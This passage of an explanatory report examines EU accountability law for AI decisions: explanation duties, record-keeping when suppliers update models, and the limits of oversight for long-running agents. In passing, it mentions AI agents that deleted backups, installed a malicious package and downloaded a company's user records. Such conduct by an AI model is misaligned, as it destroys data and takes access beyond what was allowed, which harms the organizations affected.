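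| AI Act, Article 13 | Records and instructions that let users interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight |
| *State v. Loomis* | Human judgment: warnings about the score, and other grounds for the sentence |
| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence, and a shift in the burden of proof when proof is too difficult |

Article 92 of the AI Act comes closer to allowing inspection, as it lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and request access to them through technical means that include source code. Source code would reveal little without the weights, but regulators with sufficient access could run their own tests or interpretability tools. They would use this power to check compliance and investigate risks across the EU, not to explain why one person was refused.

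The rules that require reasons also depend on someone being able to check those reasons. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a lender that sends an explanation nobody can question has provided information but has not been held to account.

### Companies that owe an explanation but lack the evidence

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, argues that EU law is making it clearer which organization owes an explanation, but that this organization often lacks the evidence to give one. For example, a bank might buy credit scores from a company that uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the threshold for approval.

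Suppose the bank refuses the loan in March, its supplier updates the model in June, and the applicant complains in October. The bank reruns her application on the updated model and finds that she would have needed €1,000 more income, but under the March version she would have needed €4,000 more. If the bank sends her the new figure, it won't be explaining why it refused her in March. To do that, it needs the March version, or at least a record of what that version would have done with slightly different data.

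The remedy is mostly for the bank to save the inputs and settings for each decision and to require its suppliers by contract to keep old versions available. Caputo distinguishes whether outsiders can understand a decision from whether they can identify who is responsible for it. Here the applicant knows that the bank is responsible, but missing records could still prevent her from learning why it refused her.

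### Agents that take thousands of steps

A loan decision has a short list of inputs and one result, whereas an agent's early actions affect everything it does later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's errors compound over many steps, that people check its work only at intervals, and that it meets situations its designers didn't anticipate. The paper also lists records too poor for an investigation among the failures.

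Counterfactual explanations are also harder to give for an agent. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps, and each has a 99.9% chance of coming out the same way in a rerun. The whole sequence would repeat only about 13.5% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). An honest explanation would therefore have to give frequencies from many reruns, as in the earlier example of the agent that deleted backups. A bank or hospital that rents its agent may not have the saved copies and model access needed for those reruns.

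Oversight also has to change. At ten seconds a step, reviewing 2,000 steps would take a person more than five and a half hours. A company could instead require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. That would prevent some accidents, but not harm that builds up over many steps that each look routine.

The explanation rights apply only when a system has made a decision about a person, so they would not help the organizations whose computers installed Mythos 5's malicious package. The AI Act's high-risk list depends largely on a system's intended purpose, so it may not cover an agent sold for general office work. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Agents have already caused harm during tests, and Jahangir notes that responsibility for such harm is now part of the European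 debate.

Product liability fits agents better, because a claimant doesn't have to identify one decision among thousands. She has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, and the court may presume either. But the directive compensates only individuals. A company like the one whose user records Opus 4.7 downloaded would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, where it would usually have to prove the developer's fault without the directive's presumptions.
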